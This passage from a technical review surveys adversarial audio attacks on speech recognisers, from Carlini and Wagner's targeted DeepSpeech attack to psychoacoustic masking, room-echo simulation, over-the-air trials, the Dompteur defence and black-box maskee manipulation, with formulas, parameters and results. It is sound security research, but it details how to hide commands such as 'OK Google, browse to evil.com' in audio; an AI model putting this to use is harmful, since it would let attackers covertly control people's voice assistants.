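| 50 characters per second | Margin | −18 dB | 13% |
| A sentence from classical music | Not specified | −20 dB | 10% |
| No transcript at all | Margin, adapted for silence | Below −45 dB | Below 0.6% |

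The abstract describes the altered audio as "over 99.9% similar" to the original. That figure fits the mean distortion of −31 dB only if similarity refers to power, since −31 dB is a power ratio of about 0.08%. Distortion also varied widely, with a 95% interval from −45 dB to −15 dB. At −15 dB, the perturbation's peak amplitude is 18% of the speech's.

Changing the loss lowered the mean distortion by 7 dB, which cuts the perturbation's peak amplitude by a factor of about 2.2. In the image attack, the best loss gave about a third as much distortion as the worst. The improvement on speech is smaller, and the resulting recordings may fail under a different decoder.

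Each extra character in the target required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. Longer recordings were easier to attack, which the result for silence may partly explain. If suppressing a sound takes little distortion, an attacker with a long recording can suppress unwanted sounds and keep those that already fit the target. With a short recording, the attacker has to create characters from nothing.

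DeepSpeech outputs at most one character per frame at 50 frames per second, so a target can have at most 50 characters per second of audio. A target of that length needs a character in every frame, so only one alignment is possible and the preliminary CTC step is unnecessary. In their talk, Carlini and Wagner perturbed a recording of "most of them were staring quietly at the big table" so that DeepSpeech transcribed it as the opening lines of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

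The music test used five-second clips without speech and took 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. One example on the sample page is four seconds of a Bach cello suite that DeepSpeech transcribes as "speech can be embedded in music".

### What the attacker needs

Making one adversarial example took about an hour on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card. Carlini and Wagner could run ten at once, which reduced the time to a few minutes each, but then had to fine-tune every recording separately. This is fast enough to prepare a file in advance but far too slow to alter speech as someone talks. The attacker also needs all of DeepSpeech's parameters.

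Adding slight random noise to an altered recording stopped DeepSpeech from producing the target transcript, even when the noise was too weak to affect the transcription of normal speech. Carlini and Wagner could make the recordings more robust by optimising them over many random noises, but this raised the distortion by about 10 dB. Making them survive MP3 compression raised it by about 15 dB. MP3 encoding has no usable gradient, so they compressed the audio, computed the loss, and then took the gradient as if compression had left the audio unchanged. Individual steps were probably wrong, but on average they moved the perturbation in a useful direction.

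Even so, the attack worked only when the audio was fed directly to DeepSpeech, and none of the recordings produced its target transcript when played over the air. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) note in *GhostPrefix* that the attack is also hard to use on live speech, because the perturbation is fitted to one recording and must line up with it sample by sample, and an attacker cannot know in advance what a person will say or exactly when.

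Some of the perturbations were also audible. Carlini and Wagner call the difference "subtle" on the sample page and tell visitors to listen closely for it, and many listeners in later tests could hear it. Carlini and Wagner left open whether the attack could work over the air, whether one perturbation could work on any recording, and whether an example made for one recogniser would fool another.

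### The same attack on newer recognisers

Anyone with a model's parameters can run the optimisation again on that model, rather than transfer a recording made to fool another one. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, did this with 100 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Some of their recognisers used LSTMs, the type of recurrent network in DeepSpeech, and others used Transformers.

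| Recogniser | Exact-match success | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, encoder-decoder | 66% | 14 dB |
| LSTM, CTC | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer, encoder-decoder | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, CTC | 100% | 40 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, three versions | 100% | 32–35 dB |

Attackers could control the more modern designs more easily and with quieter perturbations. Olivier and Raj found the opposite order with an untargeted attack, so the table is not a general ranking of security.

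Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, made 300 adversarial examples for each of 12 recognisers (four designs, each trained in three ways). Success rates ranged from 74% to 100%. They reported peak levels with the opposite sign to Carlini and Wagner, in whose convention the means ranged from −24 dB to −56 dB. Training with background noise and echoes helped most on one encoder-decoder model, where the success rate fell from 88% to 74% and the perturbations had to be about 3 dB louder. The success rate stayed at 100% on wav2vec 2.0 and on a Transformer.

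Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, had to change the attack for Whisper because the first token was particularly hard to move towards the target. They doubled that token's weight in the loss and, like Carlini and Wagner, used "OK Google, browse to evil.com" as the target. The revised attack succeeded on 9 to 17 of 17 recordings, depending on the version of Whisper. Multilingual versions generally resisted better than English-only ones. On the medium-sized model, each example took about 25 minutes on an Nvidia A100, a much faster card than the one used in 2018.

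Mozilla has discontinued *Project DeepSpeech*, and its code repository became read-only on 19 June 2025. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, had already called DeepSpeech "thoroughly studied" and tested a newer Transformer alongside it. A year later, Olivier and Raj complained that most attack research still relied on the same few old models. DeepSpeech still appears occasionally, for example as the target in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025).

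Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 have largely replaced DeepSpeech. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) ran an untargeted attack on the base version of each, using 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings. With the perturbation's peak limited to 0.1% of the speech's peak (−60 dB), the word error rate rose from 5.3% to 38.5% for Whisper and from 3.9% to 10.1% for wav2vec 2.0. Random noise with the same limit left both error rates almost unchanged.

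## Hiding optimised perturbations under the masking threshold

Carlini and Wagner's attack penalised energy equally at every frequency and moment, so some of the perturbation ended up where people could hear it. A louder perturbation can go unnoticed if it stays below the masking threshold, the level below which the speech makes an added sound inaudible. This threshold depends only on the original recording, so an attacker can calculate it once before optimising and penalise only the part of the perturbation that rises above it.

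### Calculating the masking threshold

Qin and colleagues used a simplified version of the hearing model behind MPEG audio compression. It starts with a short-time Fourier transform over overlapping windows, as in a recogniser's feature stage. These windows are longer, at 2,048 samples or 128 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 512 samples. Each window gives 1,025 frequency bins about 7.8 Hz apart. If s(k) is the value in bin k and N is the window length, the power in decibels is

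p(k) = 10 log₁₀ |s(k)/N|²

Whether a person hears a sound depends on its physical loudness, which nobody knows until someone plays the file at a particular volume. The model therefore assumes a playback level, shifting the scale so that the loudest bin is at 96 dB:

p̄(k) = 96 − max p + p(k)

The perturbation's power gets the same shift, which keeps it on the same scale as the speech.

The next step is to find the maskers. A bin counts as one if it meets three conditions:

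- It is a local peak, at least as loud as the bins on either side.
- It is above the threshold in quiet, the faintest level that people can hear at that frequency when there is no other sound.
- It is the strongest bin within 0.5 Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands that match the ear's own frequency resolution. Near 1,000 Hz, 0.5 Bark is roughly 80 Hz.

A frequency f in hertz converts to Bark by

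b(f) = 13 arctan(0.76f/1000) + 3.5 arctan((f/7500)²)

Each masker's level m also includes the energy of the two neighbouring bins. A masker at position b_i on the Bark scale then hides sound at position b_j up to the level

T = m − 6.025 − 0.275 b_i + slope × (b_j − b_i)

The threshold drops steeply below the masker's frequency, at 27 dB per Bark. Above that frequency, the slope for maskers louder than 40 dB is −27 + 0.37 × (m − 40) dB per Bark, where m is the masker's level in dB, so the drop becomes gentler as the masker gets louder.

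As an example, take a masker of 80 dB at 1,000 Hz, which is 8.51 Bark, and two bins that are each 250 Hz away:

| | Bin at 1,250 Hz | Bin at 750 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Masker level | 80 dB | 80 dB |
| Offset, −6.025 − 0.275 × 8.51 | −8.37 dB | −8.37 dB |
| Distance from the masker | +1.46 Bark | −1.74 Bark |
| Slope | −12.2 dB per Bark | 27 dB per Bark |
| Slope × distance | −17.86 dB | −47.00 dB |
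| Threshold from this masker | 53.8 dB | 24.6 dB |

An attacker can therefore add far more sound above the masker's frequency than below it. At 1,250 Hz, the added sound can reach about 5% of the masker's amplitude.

The global threshold θ(k) is the sum of the power that each masker allows in a bin and the threshold in quiet. The threshold in quiet is only about 2.5 dB at 1,250 Hz, so it adds almost nothing here. A second masker that also allowed 53.8 dB in this bin would double the permitted power and raise the threshold to 56.8 dB.

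Qin and colleagues treated every masker as a pure tone, which makes the threshold stricter than necessary because noise-like maskers hide more. The long window makes the threshold too lenient when it contains both the end of a vowel and the start of a pause, because the calculation doesn't distinguish between them.

### Hidden commands in Kaldi and DeepSpeech

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) applied the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to an attack on Kaldi. Because Kaldi is a hybrid recogniser, the attacker needs a target hidden Markov model state for every frame. The attack obtained these with forced alignment, a standard training tool that finds the timing at which a given text best fits a recording. If no alignment existed, it spread the target's states evenly over the clip.

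The attack limited audible changes by scaling the gradient rather than adding a masking penalty to the loss. At each step, it measured how far the accumulated changes were below the threshold in each frequency bin, added an allowance λ, and scaled the gradient by the result. A bin well below its limit, the threshold plus λ, could change freely, while a bin that had reached it stopped changing. A second scaling factor reduced changes wherever the threshold itself was low.

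With 500 steps and an allowance of 20 dB, forced alignment cut the word error rate (WER) against the target from 64% to 36%, and also reduced the audible noise. The allowance itself had a larger effect. The following results are for speech recordings, all with the same target text:

| Allowance above the threshold | WER to the target, 500 steps | WER to the target, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2% | 2% |
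| 40 dB | 11% | 5% |
| 20 dB | 36% | 22% |
| 10 dB | 93% | 77% |
| 0 dB | 138% | 129% |

Schönherr and colleagues report success in "up to 98%" of cases and a computing time of under two minutes for a ten-second file. The 98% comes from a test of 100 random pairs of speech clip and target text, which allowed up to 5,000 steps and let perturbations exceed the masking threshold by up to 40 dB, or 10,000 times the power at the threshold. The computing time is for only 500 steps on a six-core processor, but the attack was still much faster than Carlini and Wagner's. With no allowance above the threshold, at least 91 of 100 attempts succeeded within 5,000 steps. Even those perturbations were partly above the threshold, because changing one bin also affects its neighbours.

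In a soundproofed room, 22 listeners typed out what they heard. Their WER was 12.59% on the original recordings and 12.61% on the altered ones, and nobody made out the hidden command. When they heard the perturbation alone, none recognised any speech.

This test shows that the command was unintelligible, but listeners could still hear that something had changed. In a second test, 27 people rated the quality of altered speech, music and birdsong against the originals. Versions made with hearing thresholds scored significantly higher than those made without, but usually lower than the originals. The main exception was one birdsong clip, whose altered versions often scored about as high as the original.

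Szurley and Kolter used a smoother penalty in their attack on DeepSpeech. They multiplied the perturbation's power in each bin by a weight of 10^(−0.06θ), where θ is the masking threshold in decibels. The weight is 0.0006 in a bin with a threshold of 53.8 dB and 0.25 in one with a threshold of 10 dB, so the same power adds about 420 times as much to the penalty in the second bin. Unlike a strict limit, this penalty keeps falling as the optimiser reduces sound that is already below the threshold.

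The weights stay fixed throughout the attack, so Szurley and Kolter could rewrite the penalty as a calculation on the audio samples and avoid a Fourier transform at every step. Increasing the penalty's share of the total loss soon brought PESQ, the automatic quality score, close to its maximum of 4.5. Increasing that share further made some attacks fail. Szurley and Kolter did not run a listening test.

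### Qin and colleagues' attack on Lingvo

Lingvo is an encoder-decoder recogniser based on Listen, Attend and Spell. To attack it, Qin and colleagues minimised

L = L_net + α · L_mask

L_net is the cross-entropy loss for the target sentence, which falls as Lingvo assigns more probability to each correct token. L_mask is a hinge loss, the average over all bins of the perturbation's excess over the threshold:

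L_mask = (1/1025) Σ_k max(p̄_δ(k) − θ(k), 0)

Here p̄_δ(k) is the perturbation's level in bin k. In the example above, the threshold at 1,250 Hz was 53.8 dB, so a perturbation of 60 dB in that bin exceeds it by 6.2 dB and adds 0.006 to the average. A perturbation of 50 dB adds nothing, so the optimiser can use any level up to the threshold without penalty.

Logarithms made the optimisation unstable, so Qin and colleagues compared powers instead of decibels. On this scale, a 10 dB excess over a threshold of 50 dB adds 900,000 units of power, but the same excess over a threshold of 10 dB adds only 90. The loss therefore barely penalises a faint but audible sound in a quiet part of the spectrum.

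Qin and colleagues found it difficult to minimise both losses from the start. A large perturbation exceeds the threshold in many places, and bringing it down while also producing the target sentence is hard. They therefore divided the attack into two stages:

1. For 1,000 steps, α is zero and the optimiser looks for a small perturbation that works. No sample may initially change by more than 2,000 steps on the 16-bit scale. As in Carlini and Wagner's attack, the limit shrinks after each success.
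2. For another 4,000 steps, the peak limit no longer applies and the masking loss takes over, with α starting at 0.05.

The best value of α, the weight on masking, differs between recordings, so the attack adjusts it during the second stage. It raises α by 20% every 20 steps if Lingvo outputs the exact target, and lowers it by 20% every 50 steps if Lingvo does not. Checking for failure less often gives the optimiser time to recover the target after each increase.

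The attack does not need two separate stages. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, included the masking loss from the first step, with a small weight that increased only after a run of successes. Against an end-to-end recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit, their attack found a working perturbation for 95.5% of clip and target pairs, compared with 94.5% for an attack without masking. Starting with a weak masking penalty seems to matter more than using a separate stage.

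Qin and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, each with a different target sentence of about the same length as the original. Lingvo output the exact target every time.

### How inaudible the perturbations were

For the listening study, Qin and colleagues also attacked 100 of these recordings with Carlini and Wagner's method, using the same target sentences. They recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed control questions, and asked the rest to use headphones. Each person did one of three tests and could replay the clips.

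| Test | Comparison value | Masked perturbation | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% (clean clips) | 23% | 66% |
| Picked the original from a pair | 50% (guessing) | 66% | 82% |
| Judged a pair identical | 85% (truly identical clips) | 76% | 24% |

In the first test, which is the closest to a victim's experience, the difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. The second test shows that listeners could sometimes hear the perturbations. If they guessed whenever they couldn't hear the difference, a score of 66% means that they heard it in about a third of the pairs. For Carlini and Wagner's method, the same calculation gives nearly two thirds.

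Ettenhofer and colleagues got a less favourable result. Their 25 listeners judged 82% of the original clips clean, but only 36% of the clips with masked perturbations and 14% of those from the attack without masking. The listeners judged masked clips identical to the originals 44% of the time, compared with 90% for identical pairs. Ettenhofer and colleagues used a more detailed masking model than Qin and colleagues, which treated tones and noise separately, so a more detailed model alone does not guarantee a less audible attack. The two studies also differ in recogniser, target sentences and optimisation, any of which could explain the difference in results.

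Both studies support using masking to make a perturbation less noticeable. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' study, listeners ranked the masked clips highest for quality among four kinds of attack, although their average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was only 7 dB, compared with 23 dB without masking.

### The cost of surviving room echo

These attacks assume that the audio is fed directly to the recogniser. To prepare a recording for playback in a room, an attacker can simulate the echo by convolving the recording with a room impulse response, which describes the delay and strength of each reflection for a given loudspeaker and microphone position. The convolution adds together all the delayed copies of the recording.

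An attacker who doesn't know the room can optimise the average loss over many simulated ones:

minimise E_t [ L_net(t(x + δ), y) ]

Here t is a randomly chosen room and y is the target sentence. Qin and colleagues generated 1,000 rooms for the optimisation and another 100 for testing. At each step, they drew a random room and followed the gradient for that room. They first found the smallest peak limit at which the perturbation worked in one random room. They then raised the limit by 300 units on the 16-bit scale and looked for a perturbation that worked in ten random rooms at once.

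A room filters the speech and the perturbation in the same way, so a perturbation below the masking threshold before playback should stay roughly below it afterwards. This approximation is best when most of the room's echo energy falls within one analysis window. Qin and colleagues could therefore keep using the original recording's threshold instead of recalculating it for every room.

They tested 100 recordings in the simulated rooms and repeated the listening study:

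| Attack | Exact target in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, no room simulation | 0% | 23% |
| Room simulation, no masking | 63% | 100% |
| Room simulation and masking | 50% | 83% |

Carlini and Wagner's method also scored 0%. In the study of the room attacks, 6% of listeners heard noise in clean clips, compared with 19% in the earlier study. Qin and colleagues suggest that the obvious noise in some clips made the clean ones easier to recognise.

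A perturbation that works in many different rooms has to be stronger, and masking could hide only part of the extra sound. Raising the peak limit by 400 steps instead of 300 increased success only from 63% to 65%. Listeners still preferred the sound of the masked version in 91% of direct comparisons. But the refinement failed for 19% of the recordings, which never worked in eight of ten random rooms during the optimisation. The 50% success rate appears to cover only the other 81%. If so, the rate across all recordings would be about 40%.

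All of these figures come from simulation. Qin and colleagues state that their recordings do not work fully over the air.

### Attempts in real rooms

Szurley and Kolter did play their recordings through a loudspeaker, but in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb reflections. In one set-up, two loudspeakers about 10 cm apart played the speech and the perturbation separately, with the microphone about 15 cm away. DeepSpeech, with a language model correcting its output, produced the exact target transcription in three of four trials. *Imperio* points out that such conditions never occur in ordinary rooms.

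The attack in *Imperio* worked in several real rooms that the attackers had not measured, even without a direct path between loudspeaker and microphone. It simulated rooms by drawing random values for their dimensions, their reverberation time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. These simulated rooms produced more robust recordings than measured impulse responses did. The target was again Kaldi, and masking was optional. The attacker must be able to prepare many recordings and choose the most robust ones.

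Ettenhofer and colleagues had much less success with their end-to-end recogniser. They generated new room responses at every step, and in simulation their combined attack reached a WER of 26% against the target. When they played the recordings in a small office, with the microphone 50 cm from the loudspeaker, every version of the attack had a WER close to 100% and none produced a complete target sentence. The combined attack was also easy to hear, with only 6% of its clips judged clean.

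Part of the problem was that the simulated rooms varied too widely. When Ettenhofer and colleagues restricted the reverberation time to between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, which seemed to match the office, the attack without masking produced the exact target in 8.4% of playbacks. Two of the 50 recordings worked every time. An attacker who can measure the room therefore has an advantage, though it was small in this experiment. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation also left out distortions from the loudspeaker and microphone.

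Protopopov (2026) tested masking on wav2vec 2.0 in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, using a portable loudspeaker and a laptop's microphone. The attack simulated over 700 rooms, limited the sound to frequencies that ordinary devices can reproduce, and shifted the recording by random amounts so that the attack did not depend on how the recogniser's frames lined up.

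| Version of the attack | Exact target | WER to the target | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking penalty | 0% | 44% | 1 hour |
| Masking penalty, weight 0.15 | 40% | 9% | 11.5 hours |
| Masking penalty, no room simulation | 0% | 87% | 1.1 hours |

The attack was more effective with masking, although Protopopov had expected the opposite. The longer optimisation may explain this better than the masking. The program raised the penalty's weight only after the recording worked in every simulated room, so the masked version went through many more rounds of correction. A fair comparison would give the unmasked attack the same 11.5 hours. The evidence is also limited, since each row comes from ten playbacks of a single recording.

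The perturbation still sounded like noise. Protopopov had aimed for a weight of 1, but the number of steps grew roughly exponentially as the weight rose, and 10,000 steps took more than two days.

There is little other evidence on masked perturbations against current recognisers. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) notes that recent attacks on wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper typically use standard gradient-based objectives. High success rates on those models therefore don't show that perturbations kept below the masking threshold would also succeed.

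### Removing what people cannot hear

If an attack hides in sound that people cannot hear, a recogniser could discard that sound before transcribing. Schönherr and other researchers built *Dompteur*, a version of Kaldi that does this. It calculates the hearing threshold for the incoming audio and sets every frequency bin below the threshold plus a margin Φ to zero. It also removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which contribute little to speech. The researchers trained the recogniser from scratch on filtered audio.

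Ordinary Kaldi uses inaudible sound. Its WER on clean speech rose from 5.9% to 8.7% when the researchers removed everything below the hearing threshold. After retraining with both filters, the WER on filtered speech was 6.1%, so the recogniser could do almost as well without the inaudible sound.

The original masked attack failed completely against *Dompteur* because the filter removed the sound it relied on. The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and optimised the attack to account for it. They tried to make the system transcribe 50 recordings as "send secret financial report", and kept the least noisy success for each. Segmental SNR averages the signal-to-noise ratio over 16-millisecond segments.

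| Recogniser and attack | Successful recordings | Mean segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, no masking | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| *Dompteur*, Φ = 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| *Dompteur*, Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| *Dompteur*, Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| *Dompteur*, Φ = 14 dB | 0 of 50 | — |

Filtering exactly at the hearing threshold did not prevent any attacks. It forced the perturbation above the threshold, but the result was only 2.4 dB noisier than an ordinary attack without masking. Larger margins gave strong protection but also discarded sound that people can hear. With a 14 dB margin, the WER on clean speech was 7.8%, compared with 5.6% for a recogniser with only the frequency limits.

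In the main result, attackers had to add 24.3 dB more noise to attack *Dompteur* at a margin of 12 dB than in masked attacks on Kaldi. Only two recordings succeeded against *Dompteur* at that margin. In a listening test with 355 people, quality ratings differed significantly between the kinds of recording, and the researchers conclude that attacks on *Dompteur* are clearly noticeable.

The zero successes at 14 dB depend partly on how the attack handled the filter. The optimiser received no gradient for bins that the filter had set to zero, so it could not identify which of them were worth raising above the threshold. A different search might find them. The researchers acknowledge that other recordings, targets or attack strategies could succeed.

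They tested the defence only on Kaldi, although they argue that it would work with any recogniser. A neural network used to clean the audio first could itself be attacked. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* reports attacks on four networks that remove noise from speech. The attack cut the perturbation back to the masking threshold after each step, and could make all four networks output unintelligible speech, even from nearly clean recordings.

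## Altering masked sound without access to the model

*Dompteur* reports that deleting all sound below the hearing threshold made ordinary Kaldi produce about one more mistake in every 35 words, even though the deletion was not optimised to cause mistakes. Wu and Rajan turn this dependence on inaudible sound into an attack. They leave the maskers in a recording unchanged and alter only the maskees, the quieter sounds that the maskers hide. The attack has no target phrase and uses no gradient. It works if the recogniser was relying on the hidden sound and its transcript changes.

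In the published version of the paper, the method is called SPAT. Wu (2025) gives the full name as Speech Psychoacoustic Adversarial Tool in the doctoral thesis *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification*.

### Three ways to change a maskee

Like the white-box attacks that hide perturbations, the attack starts from a masking threshold. It then either deletes the sound below the threshold or raises it to the threshold using its original phase or an estimated one.

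In the earlier example, a masker of 80 dB at 1,000 Hz hid sound at 1,250 Hz up to a level of 53.8 dB. Suppose the recording contains a 40 dB component at 1,250 Hz, and its value in the Fourier transform is 3 + 4i, which has a magnitude of 5. Raising the component by 13.8 dB, to the 53.8 dB limit, multiplies its magnitude by 4.9.

| Manipulation | New value | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Raise, original phase | 14.7 + 19.6i | 19.5 |
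| Raise, estimated phase | Magnitude 24.5, new angle | 19.5 to 29.5 |
| Delete | 0 | 5 |

One way of raising a maskee keeps the original phase and only scales the complex number. The other uses the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which estimates phases from magnitudes. The algorithm starts with arbitrary phases, builds a waveform and computes its spectrum. It keeps the phases from this spectrum, restores the desired magnitudes and repeats. Because neighbouring frames overlap, only some combinations of phases fit together, and the repetition moves towards one of them. The estimated phases can still differ from the original ones, which makes the change to the waveform larger for the same magnitude. Wu's comparison with rival attacks covers only deletion and raising with the original phase.

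Such changes can affect a recogniser because masking extends beyond a single mel band, while the feature stage computes a separate value for each band. If the masker and the masked sound fall into the same band, the masker supplies nearly all the energy and the feature hardly changes. With narrow bands, the component at 1,250 Hz falls into a different band from the masker at 1,000 Hz. If it is the main sound in its band, raising it by 13.8 dB adds 3.2 to the natural logarithm of the band's energy. Deleting it leaves the band almost empty, so the logarithm drops sharply.

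### Which frames to change

Wu and Rajan apply these manipulations to all frames, to a random selection, or to the "important" frames, which most influence the transcript. Changing fewer frames leaves more of the recording intact but creates fewer opportunities for transcription errors.

An attacker can alter all frames or random ones without querying a recogniser. Finding the important frames takes queries, because the attacker has to see how altering each one changes the transcript. Testing one frame at a time in a five-second clip with 30 frames per second would take 150 queries. Wu describes the whole method as needing neither the model's internals nor its transcripts, but this is true only when the attacker alters all frames or random ones.

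When applied to all frames, the attack is fixed signal processing. It uses no surrogate model, so it does not rely on a perturbation transferring from one model to another. The same altered file goes to every recogniser, and the attack succeeds against any that depend on masked sound.

### The earlier Kenansville attack

In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) had already caused transcription errors using only signal processing. They imagined the method being used by a dissident whose government automatically transcribes phone calls and searches the text for keywords. The title comes from a recogniser that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville".

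The attack splits a recording into components, deletes the weakest and rebuilds the sound from the rest. The components are either the frequencies of a Fourier transform or the output of singular spectrum analysis, which derives them from the recording itself. A binary search sets the cut-off, deleting more while the recogniser still gets the word right and restoring some of the sound once it fails. The search stops after at most 15 queries.

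Its cut-off does not account for masking. In the example above, the masker at 1,000 Hz hides sound at 750 Hz only up to 24.6 dB, so a 40 dB component there is audible. A cut-off at 45 dB would delete both this component and the one at 1,250 Hz. Wu and Rajan's method would change only the component at 1,250 Hz.

Abdullah and colleagues tested the attack on recordings of the 1,000 most common English words. On all five recognisers in this test, it caused errors on at least 85% of the words before the distortion reached the average level introduced by GSM, the speech codec of 2G phones. They also deleted half the components of a single speech sound, about 31 milliseconds long, within a sentence. Vowels were the most sensitive to the Fourier version of the attack, and one damaged sound could cause errors in the words after it. Many of the altered recordings still caused errors after passing through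 a mobile phone network.

The evidence for transfer is weaker than it looks because Abdullah and colleagues calculated it from distortion instead of playing each altered recording to a second recogniser. They counted a recording made for model A as likely to work on model B if its distortion was at least the average for successful recordings made for B. By this rule, recordings made for Google's phone-call model should work on the other four models at rates from 42% to 87%, while those made for DeepSpeech should work on the phone-call model only 3% of the time. The rule assumes that only the amount of distortion matters. It also fails when A and B are the same model, because it would count only the recordings with at least average distortion, although all of them had worked on that model. The published table nevertheless gives 100% in these cases.

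In a listening study, 61 people transcribed a phone conversation in which some parts were altered. They were 98% accurate on the unaltered parts and 90% accurate on the altered ones. Abdullah and colleagues concluded that the attack didn't impede comprehension, because the p-value of 0.024 was above their significance threshold of 0.01. But missing a strict threshold doesn't show that there was no difference. People still understood most of what they heard, but their error rate was about five times as high on the altered parts.

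The attack was much less effective in later tests. Olivier and Raj ran the Fourier version on LSTM, Transformer and wav2vec 2.0 recognisers, using clean LibriSpeech recordings. It did not raise the word error rate (WER) significantly at signal-to-noise ratios above 20 dB, and below that level people could easily hear the change. *DistriBlock* (2023), a study of attack detection, reports a similar result for settings of 10, 15 and 25 dB. Only the strongest setting, 10 dB, was a genuine threat. At that setting the cut-off is 10% of the signal's power, compared with about 0.3% at 25 dB.

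Olivier and Raj noticed that the recordings Abdullah and colleagues released were of lower quality than those in LibriSpeech. They suggest that the attack may work best on speech that recognisers already find difficult. They also warn that the two sets of results are hard to compare because the studies measured distortion differently.

### Results on DeepSpeech, Sphinx and Google

Wu and Rajan tested DeepSpeech, Sphinx and Google's commercial service on 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech and 200 from Common Voice. The attack succeeded on 80–99% of clips, with lower rates on Common Voice, where the word error rate (WER) was around 0.4–0.5. PESQ, the automatic quality score, ranged from 3.1 to 4.3.

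The clearest advantage of deleting maskees is speed. Deletion took 2.5 seconds per clip, against 780 seconds for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which needs thousands of optimisation steps. But deletion only makes a recogniser transcribe the clip wrongly, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack makes DeepSpeech output an exact sentence.

Wu and Rajan also played Carlini and Wagner's recordings, made for DeepSpeech, to the other two recognisers. The recordings disturbed Sphinx much more often than Google's service, causing at least one error in 77% of cases on Sphinx and 33% on Google. A perturbation fitted to one recogniser therefore often disturbs another a little. These errors do not mean that the second recogniser output the chosen sentence, which targeted attacks on speech almost never achieve.

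### How many errors the attack caused

Wu and Rajan counted any error as a success. They did not report or subtract the recognisers' errors on the unaltered clips, so the success rates and the WER may include errors that the attack did not cause.

Carlini and Wagner's recordings provide a partial check, since 67% of them produced no error on Google. A perturbation aimed at DeepSpeech would rarely correct a mistake that Google was already making, so Google's error rate on the unaltered clips was probably no higher than about 33%. If Wu and Rajan used comparable clips and the same reference for both attacks, at least 47 percentage points of an 80% success rate on Google came from the change to the maskees. By the same reasoning, Sphinx's error rate on unaltered clips could have been as high as 77%, so the attack may have contributed as little as three points.

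*Dompteur* provides the nearest independent measurement of deletion: Kaldi's WER rose by 2.8 percentage points on 333 clean recordings of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. This is small compared with a WER of 0.4–0.5. The recognisers, the recordings and the details of the masking calculation all differ, and any of them could account for part of the gap. But Kaldi's result makes it hard to believe that deleting masked sound ruins most transcripts of clear speech, and it is consistent with an attack that adds a few errors per hundred words. In a 20-word sentence, an extra 2.8% chance of an error per word gives about a 43% chance of at least one extra error, so a criterion that counts any error can make such an effect look large.

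### Why the quality score fell

An inaudible change should leave PESQ close to its maximum of 4.5. Some versions scored as high as 4.3, but others scored as low as 3.1.

Part of the drop may occur because PESQ uses its own model of hearing, which can penalise a change that the masking calculation treats as inaudible. The drop may also come from changes that a person could hear. For example, the attack raises many maskees at once. Ten neighbouring components at the same threshold have ten times the power of one, or 10 dB more, and together they may exceed what the masker can hide.

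Rebuilding the waveform from the altered frames adds further errors. The frames overlap, and their new values rarely match exactly in the overlap, so some energy ends up at frequencies and times that the attacker did not intend to change. Using an estimated phase makes this mismatch worse. Also, when a long frame runs from a vowel into a pause, nothing masks the sound that the attack amplifies in the pause.

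Wu and Rajan's paper reports no listening test, so its claim that people hear no difference depends on the masking model and PESQ. Wu's thesis includes a listening test in an appendix and describes the altered audio as "indistinguishable to humans", which is hard to reconcile with a PESQ of 3.1. In Huang and Toda's study, listeners rated recordings with a similar PESQ well below the originals. However, those recordings had a different kind of distortion, and the changes may well be inaudible in the versions of Wu and Rajan's attack that scored above 4. A high success rate from one version and a high PESQ from another do not show that a single version can achieve both.

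### Why success was lower on Common Voice

The simplest explanation is that the audiobook passages in LibriSpeech tend to be longer than the sentences in Common Voice, so they contain more words that can be transcribed wrongly. If an attack gave each word an independent 15% chance of an error, it would cause at least one error in 80% of ten-word sentences and 96% of 20-word sentences. The difference in length could therefore produce the gap between the datasets even if the attack did the same damage to each word.

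Length can't be the only explanation, because errors on Common Voice were not spread evenly. With a WER of 0.45 and independent errors, fewer than one ten-word sentence in 100 would come through intact. If the success rate was near 80%, about 20 in 100 did. Some clips must therefore have lost most of their words while others lost none. Volunteers recorded Common Voice on their own equipment, so the clips vary in microphone and background noise, and a recogniser may have struggled with the poor ones even before they were altered.

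If removing weak sound does most harm to recordings that are already difficult, as Olivier and Raj suggest for the Kenansville attack, the attack should have succeeded more often on Common Voice, not less. Their suggestion is compatible with the explanation based on clip length only if difficulty raises the number of errors per clip while length determines whether a clip has any. The error rates on the unaltered clips would settle much of this.

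Background noise could also limit the attack, particularly for deletion. Noise can itself act as a masker, and if it already covers the faint parts of the speech, changing them removes little that the recogniser could use.

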